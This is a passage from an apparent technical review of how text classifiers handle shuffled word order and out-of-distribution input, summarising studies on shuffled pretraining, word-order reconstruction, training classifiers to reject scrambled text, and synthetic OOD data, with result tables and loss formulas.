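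How far the words move also matters to human readers. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of the brain's language network by Mollica and colleagues. The network responded about as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones when related words stayed close together, but its response fell to the level for a list of unconnected words when scrambling scattered them.

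### Models that learned from scrambled text

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on normal text. It kept about 97% of its usual accuracy on MNLI and scored 92.0% instead of 94.0% on SST-2. If these tasks depended heavily on word order, the model should have done badly on intact sentences.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar result with a larger RoBERTa, which scored 90.6% on MNLI when trained normally and 87.7% when trained on shuffled text. On the first part of ANLI, a harder inference set, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, not far above guessing.

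But these networks had already been pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* removed that advantage by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled. A second version shuffled chunks of up to four words. A control version used words drawn at random from the whole collection, according to their frequency. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on normal sentences.

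The table gives accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, where it gives a correlation multiplied by 100. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Four-word chunks shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences | Words drawn from whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
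| MNLI (inference) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 53.7 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 52.5 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 0.9 |

Excluding CoLA, where scores varied widely between training runs, shuffling words within sentences lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average, while drawing words from the whole collection lowered them by 18. Shuffling within a sentence preserves which words occur together, and this mattered far more than their order.

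The pooled headlines in the news benchmark had therefore lost more information than ordinary shuffled headlines would have.

The 89.7% score on PAWS is surprising, since swapping two words in a PAWS example can reverse the right answer. The model probably reached this score by learning to use word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy on intact text barely changed on QNLI but fell noticeably on most other tasks. PAWS, RTE and CoLA depended most on normal order. Models could still exceed 80% on MNLI and SST-2.

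Pretraining on shuffled text also left large gaps in grammar. In one test, the models had to choose between singular and plural verbs when other nouns stood between the verb and its subject. The model pretrained on normal text was right 91.2% of the time, and the one pretrained on shuffled text was right 59.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that models pretrained on shuffled text still hold information about normal word order. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in an intact sentence, using a model's features for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the model pretrained on normal text and 71.8% for the one pretrained on shuffled text. It was right 50.2% of the time for a model with no information about position.

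They identified three ways in which this information could have survived:

- The original researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that the network reads. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, which taught the network that neighbouring positions matter.
- Shuffling a short sentence often puts some of the original neighbours back together by chance.
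- Short and long sentences tend to use different words, so the words themselves give some information about the length of the sentence and where its boundaries are.

The third explanation was tested by training small models on randomly drawn words. A model learned a meaningful pattern of positions when the words in short and long sentences came from different distributions, but not when all sentences used the same distribution.

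They also found tasks on which fine-tuning could not make up for shuffled pretraining. In one, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The answer depends on who did the explaining. Accuracy on a set of such problems fell from 73.5% to 62.9%, about the same as for the model with no position information. On COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect, accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 59.7%.

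The reply weakens the claim that word co-occurrence alone explains the high scores. But it doesn't show that word order matters much for sentiment or topic, because the shuffled models retained mostly local information about order, and the tasks that depended more on order were not sentiment or topic tasks.

### Putting the words back in order

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* tested whether the words in a sentence determine their order. Its search method starts with a random order, cuts the sentence in several places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and stops after many attempts without an improvement.

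The table compares the reconstructed sentences with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Identical texts score 100. None of the sentences had internal punctuation.

| Words in sentence | Yelp reviews | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| 10–19 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 51.6 |
| 20–29 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
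| 30–39 | 35.7 | 38.8 | 27.2 |
| 40–49 | 24.7 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

Three people also rated 250 of the Wikipedia reconstructions. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, more than half of the reconstructions had a similar or identical meaning to the original, but the share dropped sharply for longer sentences. The paper concludes that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different.

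That conclusion seems too strong. The search returns a single order to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, so a successful reconstruction doesn't rule out other sensible orders with different meanings. "More than half" also leaves many short sentences that changed meaning or became unreadable. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, note that scrambled sentences often have several valid orders, which makes restoration hard to grade. They therefore built their benchmark from fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has only one accepted order.

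In the iterative-shuffling study's more useful experiment for detectors, the researchers fine-tuned BERT as a classifier on normal text, then compared its results on randomly ordered words and on reconstructed sentences. Scores are percent accuracy, except for CoLA, whose score is again a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order restored by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
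| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Shuffling the words lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 18.2 points, and reordering them with GPT-2 recovered 13.9 of those points. GPT-2 had only the shuffled words to work with, so most of the information needed for the right label must have survived the shuffling. But BERT couldn't use all of it until GPT-2 had put the words in order.

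Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, trained GPT-2 models to restore scrambled text directly. They took models pretrained only on scrambled text and fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original passages. The model for full shuffles exactly restored 23% of spoken English passages averaging 12 words, but only 1% of book passages averaging 47 words. These figures aren't an upper limit, since a model with normal pretraining might do considerably better.

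When the researchers shuffled tokens only within windows of three, exact restoration rose from 17% on the short texts to 25% on the long ones, so length alone did not make restoration harder. Longer sentences give a model more context, which helps as long as related words stay near each other.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the failed attempts to restore fully shuffled text as fluent but unfaithful. "Fluent" seems generous, since the paper's printed example is still garbled at the end of training. Average perplexity under an ordinary GPT-2 was 6,143 for the shuffled input, 1,398 for the output, and 129 for intact text. The gap between shuffled and intact text also shows how strongly perplexity reacts to a full shuffle, although averages can't be converted into an AUROC.

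Whether a scramble can be undone also depends on whether it follows a rule. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) experiments with artificial languages made by rearranging English. One uses a random order, while another applies a fixed rearrangement, so "He packs his very heavy suit case" and the version beginning "They pack" are reordered in the same way. A model that learns the rule could reverse it without guessing the likely original sentence.

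Some newer models may also be trained directly to repair scrambled text. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) includes a pretraining task in which the model restores passages with 5% to 10% of their words shuffled. A detector built on such a model might respond less to light scrambling, though the task trains the model to repair text rather than flag it.

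### Length, negation and who did what

A few invented examples show why some short scrambles are easy to understand and others are not.

| Scrambled text | Sensible originals | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| "airport snow closes Denver" | "Snow closes Denver airport" | the whole message |
| "not film the good is" | "The film is not good" | the whole message |
| "is not good film it bad the is" | "The film is good, it is not bad" or "The film is bad, it is not good" | the subject, but not the verdict |
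| "rebukes court president" | "Court rebukes president" or "President rebukes court" | the subject, but not who did what |
| "rebukes senators president" | "President rebukes senators" | the whole message |

The exact statement is harder to recover from a longer shuffled sentence because its words can be arranged in many more ways. Four different words have 24 possible orders, while 20 have about 2.4 quintillion. Most of those orders are gibberish, but a longer sentence usually has more nouns, verbs and modifiers that could plausibly go together in different ways. The general subject may be clearer, though, because there are more words to suggest it.

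Negation survives shuffling when the negative word could apply to only one part of the sentence. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, one sentence says that some people "weren't" operating at the level of metaphor and the other says that they "were". RoBERTa still labelled the pair a contradiction after shuffling. The two sentences share nearly all their other words, so the "n't" is enough to identify the contradiction. In the film example with both "good" and "bad", the reader has to know which word "not" applied to, and this can't be recovered from the words alone.

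Reversing who did what to whom is the hardest case for a method that relies on probability. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* gives the example of a hungry cat chasing a scared mouse. The same words can describe the mouse chasing the cat, but a language model is likely to assign a higher probability to the ordinary version. In one actual reconstruction, Mao's essay on a thesis by Marx and Lenin became an essay by Marx and Lenin on a thesis by Mao.

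Guessing the original order of shuffled words by choosing the most probable one is a particular problem for news, which often reports events because they are unexpected. For example, the most probable order for the words of "Man bites dog" is "Dog bites man". *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* makes the general objection that syntax concerns the order a speaker actually used, which may not be the most likely one.

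English also marks these roles in a few ways besides word order. "Rebukes" needs a singular subject, so the last headline in the table has only one grammatical reading. Pronouns such as "he" and "him" also distinguish subjects from objects. Russian marks subjects and objects with word endings, so *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* warns against extending its English results to such languages. A reordered Russian sentence is more likely to be grammatical than a reordered English one, and it may mean nearly the same as the original.

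Language models may not benefit much from those endings. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual models that predict missing words. Full scrambling brought their word-level accuracy close to zero in every language, including Russian. But scrambling also made the input unlike normal text, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments can't separate the effect of that unfamiliarity from the effect of losing word order.

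### Is the detector blind, or does it recover the message?

The second explanation can't be right in any strong sense for the headline benchmark, because its pooled headlines have no original message to recover. A detector that accepts one of these headlines can have recognised its subject at most.

There is some evidence that networks can partly reconstruct ordinary sentences after shuffling. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa and two related networks labelled more shuffles correctly when words were placed near the parts of speech that usually surround them. Older types of network did not show this pattern. Shuffles of shorter sentences were also somewhat more likely to be labelled correctly. Both results are consistent with a network reconstructing parts of the original sentence, but phrases that survived the shuffling could also explain them.

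The MNLI results suggest that BERT does not fully recover the original order of shuffled text. GPT-2's help in restoring the order regained about three quarters of the lost accuracy, and it would have made little difference if BERT had already worked out the order itself. These older classifiers most plausibly use individual words and some local combinations, and miss much of the meaning that a careful reader could still recover. Large language models may recover more of it, since they can sometimes answer questions from shuffled facts.

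Pairs like the last two headlines in the table could help tell the explanations apart. A detector that recovers messages should rate "rebukes senators president" as less anomalous than "rebukes court president", because only the first has a single grammatical reading. A detector that depends on vocabulary should show no consistent difference across many such pairs. None of these studies made that comparison.

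A detector meant to flag text from outside the training distribution should flag a scrambled sentence even if its meaning can be recovered. A person who understands "airport snow closes Denver" also notices that the word order is wrong. The detector needs this ability to recognise scrambling, which is separate from the ability to understand the sentence.

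## Training models to reject scrambled text

Models like BERT and RoBERTa learn to recognise scrambled sentences quite easily when trained on examples. Ordinary training does not teach them this, because every training sentence is intact and has a label. Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies, and the best detected more than 95% of damaged inputs on each of their five datasets. There is much less evidence that such training helps a detector recognise fluent text on new subjects, which most companies care about more.

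### A cutoff, flat predictions or an extra label

The simplest remedy is to keep the classifier unchanged and reject any input whose top-label probability is below a cutoff. Gupta and colleagues did this in the test described in the section on classifier confidence. They applied temperature scaling, then chose the cutoff that caught as much damaged text as possible without lowering accuracy by more than three points. This remedy therefore needs some damaged examples, but only to choose the cutoff.

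The other two remedies train the classifier on damaged text. One of them pushes its predictions on such text towards equal probabilities for all labels by raising their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N)

With three labels, probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.15, while three equal probabilities have the maximum of about 1.10. For an intact text x with label y and a damaged text x̃, training minimises

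loss = −log p(y | x) − λ × H(p(· | x̃))

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the correct label on intact text and flattens the predictions on damaged text. The classifier still needs a cutoff before it can reject anything.

The last remedy adds the label "invalid" to the existing ones and trains the classifier to give it to damaged text:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(invalid | x̃)

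The classifier then rejects an input when "invalid" gets the highest probability, so it needs no cutoff. The extra label should help with texts that are intact but ambiguous. A review that praises and complains equally might get 0.5 for positive and 0.5 for negative, the same output that entropy training teaches the classifier to give for scrambled text. With a third probability for "invalid", the classifier can give the review 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, which distinguishes it from scrambled text.

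To train both kinds of model, Gupta and colleagues took half the training examples, damaged each one in all nine of their ways, and continued training a RoBERTa-base classifier already trained on the task. With too many examples of gradient-based damage, the network sometimes began giving every input the same label, and using fewer of them fixed this. The researchers set λ to 0.1 because large values tended to lower accuracy on intact text.

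### A sign error in the printed formulas

The entropy term comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, who deleted words instead of shuffling them. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They then fine-tuned their models to maximise

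Σ log p(y | x) + λ × Σ H(p(· | x̃))

where x̃ is a shortened input. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. On the reading-comprehension task, questions now shrank to an average of 5.0 words before the answer changed, compared with 2.3 before.

The plus sign is correct there because the quantity is to be maximised. Gupta and colleagues also print a plus sign, but in a loss, which training minimises. Minimising the loss as printed would make the classifier more confident on damaged text. Their experiments must have used the correct sign, since average confidence on damaged text fell considerably and agreement with the original labels dropped to about 35%.

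The formula in Sinha and colleagues has a similar problem. It minimises the sum of y log p(y | x) and the entropy, so it would also lower the probability of the correct label on intact text. Changing the minimum to a maximum corrects both terms. The minus signs in the loss above are correct for reimplementing either method.

### What the remedies caught and what they cost

Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on intact text, followed by the percentage of damaged inputs that the classifier rejected. Each available transformation produced an equal share of the damaged inputs.

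| Dataset | Accuracy, untreated | Cutoff only | Entropy training and cutoff | Extra label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

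Entropy training and training with an extra label are both clearly better than a cutoff alone. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the cutoff alone, 1.2 points with entropy training and 1.9 points with the extra label. The extra label caught more of the damaged text than the other two methods on every dataset, and its accuracy loss ranged from zero on SNLI to the 1.9 points on MNLI.

These drops in accuracy don't measure how many intact texts each classifier wrongly rejected. Rejecting a text that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway doesn't change its accuracy, so the share of intact texts rejected could be larger than the drop.

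Sinha and colleagues tried entropy training on RoBERTa with one shuffled copy of each MNLI example. Accuracy on intact MNLI text rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. The share of examples for which the model gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffles fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. They note that no model got close to zero on this measure and suggest looking for better methods.

But a score of about one third is roughly the best a three-label classifier can get on this measure. The hypothetical classifier that labels every shuffle "neutral" gets the same score, and a classifier would have to identify the correct label and choose a different one to get near zero. The score implies that the trained network also gave nearly all the shuffles of an example the same label. It doesn't show whether the network gave the three labels nearly equal probabilities, as intended, or gave one label a high probability,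 so we can't tell from it whether a detector using the top-label probability would work.

### Chunks, grammar and false alarms

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, used the extra label only for text with scrambled word order. They cut sentences into chunks of one, two or three words, shuffled the chunks, and trained on equal numbers of intact and shuffled examples. A shuffled sentence only had to differ from the original, so much of it could stay in place.

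Unlike the previous experiments, this one measured false alarms directly. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the classifier labelled "invalid". For the inference tasks, only the premise was shuffled. The classifier in the MNLI and ANLI rows was trained only on MNLI, while the RTE and CoLA classifiers were each trained on their own dataset.

| Test text | Intact | Three-word chunks | Two-word chunks | Single words |
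|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 1.36 | 94.52 | 97.60 | 99.21 |
| MNLI, new genres | 1.25 | 96.20 | 98.17 | 99.49 |
| ANLI, first part | 0.70 | 99.80 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ANLI, second part | 0.50 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ANLI, third part | 1.33 | 99.83 | 99.92 | 100.00 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 94.57 | 98.19 | 99.64 |
| CoLA | 2.30 | 92.66 | 92.35 | 97.93 |

The classifier missed fewer than 1% of fully shuffled MNLI premises and wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of intact examples. By comparison, the best detector in the headline benchmark accepted about 86% of randomised headlines from familiar classes at a threshold that rejected 5% of intact ones. Those headlines, however, were much shorter and had lost their original words as well as their order.

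Text shuffled in larger chunks was usually harder to recognise, as expected, since this separates fewer neighbouring words. The classifier also worked on text from another source, catching nearly all of the shuffled premises in ANLI, possibly because most of them are long passages.

CoLA is the hardest case because many of its intact sentences are ungrammatical. A model trained with the extra label has to distinguish sentences that a linguist made slightly wrong from ones that a computer scrambled. An ordinary CoLA classifier still labeled 185 of 967 sentences shuffled in three-word chunks (19%) as grammatically acceptable, so even training on a grammar task doesn't guarantee that a network will detect shuffling.

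Pham and colleagues had tried a related approach, fine-tuning the network first on an artificial task in the style of CoLA and then on the task of interest. This made the network more sensitive to word order and improved accuracy on most of the tasks they tested, but it didn't give the network a way to reject an input. Al-Negheimish and colleagues point out that the classifiers still gave shuffled inputs the original label far more often than chance.

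### Does the training improve understanding of order?

A network could learn to recognise scrambled text without getting better at using word order in normal text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of inference examples in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In one type, the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first but doesn't follow from it. In an invented example, "The senator beside the banker resigned" does not imply "The banker resigned". A classifier that relies on shared words will get this wrong.

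A standard BERT classifier was right on 0.58% of these cases, and the classifier with the extra label was right on 38.14%. In another type of case, where the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, accuracy rose from 2.66% to 11.48%. Both of the higher figures are still below the 50% expected from guessing between "follows" and "does not follow". Accuracy stayed above 99% when the second sentence did follow.

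When the second sentence reused the first sentence's words in a different order, the trained classifier did better on pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, but worse on pairs where it did. This suggests that some of the gain came from a weaker tendency to answer "follows" rather than from better interpretation of the sentence. The researchers say they don't know what changes inside the network.

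The method partly failed on SWAG, a test in which a model reads a sentence and chooses the most likely of four endings. The researchers added the option "is invalid." during training but removed it for testing, so a successful model's accuracy should have fallen to chance, about 25%, when the words were out of order. Accuracy fell that far when they shuffled the words in the endings but barely changed when they shuffled the opening sentence.

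They traced this to the dataset. A model that saw only the endings still chose correctly 60% of the time, so the opening sentence contributed little. The test also didn't measure rejection, because the "invalid" option had been removed. A model could have recognised that the opening was shuffled but, with no way to report it, chosen the best ending anyway.

### Which kinds of damage transfer

Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of damage each and tested them on the others. The table gives the percentage of damaged inputs rejected for four of the nine kinds.

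| Trained on | Shuffled | Half the words replaced | Half the words deleted | Poorly translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 99.6 | 49.5 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| Replaced words | 49.2 | 99.1 | 19.3 | 65.2 |
| Deleted words | 94.4 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Poor translations | 21.3 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

Models trained to reject shuffled text also rejected almost all sorted and reversed text, but only a third of the sentences with deleted words. An "invalid" label may therefore mean little more than that the text is damaged in the way the training examples were. The models in the earlier table were trained and tested on the same nine kinds of damage, so they would probably do worse on other kinds.

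The classifier trained on sentences with words replaced by random ones caught only half of the shuffled sentences. It could succeed in training by detecting words that didn't belong, and shuffling adds no such words. Training on sentences with words deleted worked much better. The remaining words keep their original order, so the main clues are the broken grammar and the shorter length. Shuffling doesn't shorten a sentence, so the classifier must have learned something besides length.

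### A new source and a shuffled review

Shuffled reviews contain familiar words in an unfamiliar order, so a network must use word order to tell them from intact reviews. Text on a new subject, such as encyclopedia sentences, has normal word order but unfamiliar words, and a network can tell it from reviews by vocabulary alone. Training on one task therefore doesn't encourage a network to learn the skill needed for the other.

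Taware and colleagues added a class of shuffled sentences to the training data in one experiment and a class of ordinary Wikipedia sentences in the other. Each extra class was as large as the average existing class. The table gives their SST-2 results in percent. The shuffled test sentences were made by shuffling sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Shuffled class: shuffled reviews recognised | Wikipedia class: Wikipedia sentences recognised | Wikipedia class: shuffled reviews keeping their old label |
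|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 61.28 | 86.58 | 94.29 |
| LSTM | 33.06 | 92.35 | 92.06 |
| ULMFiT | 97.77 | 98.23 | 82.81 |
| BERT | 97.96 | 99.17 | 83.91 |

BERT trained with an extra Wikipedia class recognised nearly every Wikipedia sentence, but 83.91% of shuffled reviews still kept their original sentiment label, almost the same as the 83.02% without the extra class. The model therefore put at most about 16% of the shuffled reviews in the Wikipedia class, and some of that 16% probably switched between positive and negative instead.

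Pretraining made a big difference to recognising shuffled text. The LSTM recognised only a third of the shuffled reviews, and its accuracy on intact ones fell from 80% to 68%. BERT's accuracy on intact reviews fell by less than a percentage point. This version of SST-2 has only 6,920 training sentences, apparently too few for a network to learn normal word order from scratch. All four classifiers recognised Wikipedia sentences well, which fits the idea that vocabulary is enough for that task.

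The researchers didn't run Wikipedia sentences through the classifiers that had the shuffled class, so these experiments show the separation in one direction only. The false-alarm rates in Al-Negheimish and colleagues provide some evidence for the other direction. Their MNLI classifier rejected 1.36% of intact text from familiar genres, 1.25% from new genres and between 0.50% and 1.33% from ANLI. Learning to reject scrambled text evidently didn't make it more likely to reject fluent text from a new source.

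Accepting such text can also do harm. The RoBERTa classifier that Sinha and colleagues trained on MNLI labelled only 27% to 46% of intact ANLI examples correctly. However, ANLI has the same task and labels as MNLI, so it tests new sources more than new classes.

### Scrambled text as a substitute for real OOD text

Companies rarely have good examples of the OOD text they will encounter, so researchers often create some for training. Lang and colleagues list several methods, including changing phrases in in-domain text, mixing the internal features of different examples, and taking sentences from other collections. Shuffling the words would be the easiest way to alter a text if it worked for training.

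Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *NoiER*, tested shuffling against two other kinds of noise. In each training step they made a noisy copy of the batch by deleting words, shuffling some of them, or replacing some with randomly generated strings. They then minimised

loss = cross-entropy on intact text + α × JSD(p(· | x̃), uniform)

with α set to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The plus sign is correct here because the second term is a distance from flat predictions, which training should reduce.

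They used maximum softmax probability as the detector score on three datasets. AG's News contains headlines on four topics, Fake News contains real and fake headlines, and Corona Tweets contains tweets about Covid-19 with five sentiment labels. They used the tweets as OOD text for both headline datasets, and the headlines as OOD text for the tweets. The table gives AUROC in percent for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with each result listed under its in-domain dataset.

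| Noise used in training | AG's News | Fake News | Corona Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 64.55 | 71.75 | 94.96 |
| Shuffling only | 76.33 | 59.35 | 78.77 |
| Replacement only | 93.57 | 83.81 | 70.60 |
| Shuffling and replacement | 91.47 | 81.55 | 79.17 |
| All three | 87.57 | 83.51 | 92.43 |

Shuffling was never the best choice. Replacement beat it by 17 points on AG's News and 24 on Fake News. Shuffling beat replacement by eight points on the tweets, though it still wasn't the best choice there.

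The untreated classifiers had AUROCs of 59.94% on Fake News and 41.63% on the tweets. For AG's News, one table in the paper gives baselines of 75.87% for BERT and 76.96% for DistilBERT, but another swaps the two figures. A third table, like the first, gives 76.96% for DistilBERT. Whichever figures are correct, shuffling alone left AUROC within a point of the baseline on both sets of headlines but raised it by 37 points on the tweets. These comparisons are approximate because the figures for separate kinds of noise appear to come from validation data and the baselines from test data.

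Jang and Lukasiewicz explain the reversal by sentence length. AG's News headlines average about 10 tokens, Fake News headlines 17 and tweets 42. Shuffling or deleting a few words in a short headline can leave it readable, as in their examples "HP tumble shares on news profit" and "opposition Venezuela holds recall vote". Training a classifier to be unsure about such headlines also makes it unsure about text that is close to normal. Longer texts can be altered more heavily, and the researchers chose settings that shuffled up to 60% of the words in AG's News headlines but up to 100% in tweets.

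This explanation is plausible, but noise may simply help when it happens to resemble the OOD text in the chosen datasets. The replacement strings look like "0MUFHF" and "SD8EG". Tweets often contain user names and odd abbreviations, so a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on such strings may also do so on tweets. That would help when headlines are in-domain and tweets are OOD, but not in the opposite case. Headlines are short and leave out small words, so a tweet that has lost 40% of its words looks rather like a headline. Deletion worked best when tweets were in-domain and headlines were OOD.

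If so, the method is less convenient than it appears. The researchers chose the type and amount of noise by checking how well each setting separated in-domain from OOD text in validation data. A company with no examples of the OOD text couldn't do this, and a bad choice can hurt detection. With deletion alone on AG's News, AUROC was 64.55%, lower than with no noise.

Vocabulary also seems to explain much of what this benchmark measures. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, had an AUROC of 83.10% on AG's News. All five pretrained networks scored lower than this after training with the full mix of noise, but higher with the best mix.

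### Changing the words that decide the label

Other methods change only the words that decide the label, which seems a better way to imitate new content. Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, applied this to requests for a digital assistant. For "How much did I spend this week", their method works as follows:

1. It finds words that are much more probable when a language model knows the type of request, in this case "spend".
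2. It looks for replacements that fit the sentence but are improbable in supported requests, such as "drink" or "lose".
3. It gives less weight to generated sentences that seem likely to harm the classifier.

A banking assistant has no function that can answer "How much did I drink this week", though the question is fluent and nearly all its words are familiar. Because its grammar is normal, a network can reject the question only by learning which requests the assistant supports, or at least which words go together in them.

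Training on these sentences raised the energy score's AUROC from 94.4% to 98.9% on SNIPS, a dataset with two types of request held out as unknown. On CLINC150, which has 150 supported types, it rose from 96.7% to 97.3%. When the researchers used 14,750 Wikipedia sentences instead, AUROC on CLINC150 fell to 96.1%. Taware and colleagues had good results with Wikipedia sentences because they also tested on Wikipedia sentences. Such sentences are too easy to tell apart from the training data to stand in for unsupported requests to an assistant.

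In *OutFlip*, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021) also replace the most important word, but choose a replacement that leaves the current classifier's label unchanged. They add the new sentence, which doesn't have to be fluent, to the training data under an extra label and repeat the process. On SNIPS, the F1 score of a small convolutional classifier, averaged over classes, rose from 34 to 78 when it was trained on only a quarter of the request types, and from 73 to 90 when it was trained on three quarters. On a Korean dataset, the score rose by 16 points with a quarter of the types but fell by two with three quarters. Generated examples seem most useful when the classifier has been trained on few of the types it encounters.

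In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) try to reduce a classifier's dependence on keywords. If most training texts about the company Apple contain the word "apple", a classifier may also assign "I ate an apple this morning" to that topic. Their method adds two terms to the usual loss. The first trains the network to restore hidden keywords from the surrounding words. The second trains it to give the classes more equal probabilities when the words around the keywords are randomly removed.

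They tested it on Amazon reviews, with a quarter of the 50 product classes as in-domain and the rest as OOD. This tests novel content relatively cleanly because all the reviews come from the same source. AUROC rose from 80.56% to 85.48% with both terms, and classification accuracy didn't fall. The restoring term alone gave 83.33% and the flattening term alone 82.60%. Both terms make the network use a keyword's context, so they might also make it more responsive to shuffling, but the network could still treat that context as an unordered set of words. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) likewise makes substitute OOD text by masking words related to the known classes, and reports results competitive with the best methods.

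### Training for both

Recognising scrambled text and recognising new content are largely separate skills in these experiments. A network can learn to reject nearly all of one kind while accepting most of the other. However, training on shuffled text alone did improve detection of new content when the in-domain text was tweets.

No one appears to have trained a detector on both scrambled in-domain text and fluent text about new subjects and reported a result for each. Jang and Lukasiewicz came closest, with training noise that combined shuffling and replacement. Compared with replacement alone, the combination lowered AUROC by about two points on each set of headlines and raised it by nearly nine on the tweets, so adding shuffling seems to do only modest harm to other kinds of detection. But they didn't measure how many scrambled sentences the resulting classifiers rejected.

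More recent work has moved towards text written by large language models. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, generate substitute OOD examples this way, so they need no outside collection. They tested nine pairs of datasets, on tasks including toxic language detection and sentiment classification, and report far fewer false positives than older methods, in some cases none. But if the generated text is fluent, the Wikipedia experiment suggests that this training will do little to help models reject scrambled text.

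A practical design could add two labels instead of a single one, the first for shuffled in-domain text and the second for generated text on new subjects. A document-processing company could then rescan scrambled pages and send pages on new subjects to an expert.

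## Controls that separate vocabulary, fluency and meaning

Shuffling a sentence damages both its grammar and its meaning, so even a classifier that catches nearly all shuffled text may be detecting only the broken grammar. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers need test sets that change one property at a time. Such sets exist for image captions, harmful prompts and factual statements. Few of the researchers who built them were studying OOD detection, but their methods apply to it too.

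### A grammar checker that spots scrambled captions

CLIP models score how well a caption fits an image. ARO, a benchmark for these models, gives a model a photo's true caption and scrambled versions of it, and the model has to choose the true one. It is meant to test whether models understand how the things in a picture relate to each other.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave only the captions, without the photos, to a small language model trained to judge grammar. The model chose the true caption 74% of the time on one collection of photos and 76% on another. The best of 17 CLIP models, which also had the photos, chose it 45% and 52% of the time. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model understands pictures.

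The same flaw exaggerated the benefits of training. Hsieh and colleagues compared a CLIP model fine-tuned on true captions with one that also learned to reject captions with words swapped. With two captions to choose from, the extra training raised accuracy on shuffled captions from 63% to 87%. On false captions that read naturally, accuracy rose only from 71% to 76%, while people scored 99.5%. Most of the apparent gain in understanding probably came from spotting badly written captions. A text classifier trained to reject shuffled sentences could likewise appear to understand meaning better than it does.

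To build the natural-sounding captions, the researchers had ChatGPT change the content of true ones. "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" became a caption in which the elephant looks at the woman. People then removed any new caption that fit the photo. The researchers left out shuffled captions because they are very unlikely to be fluent.

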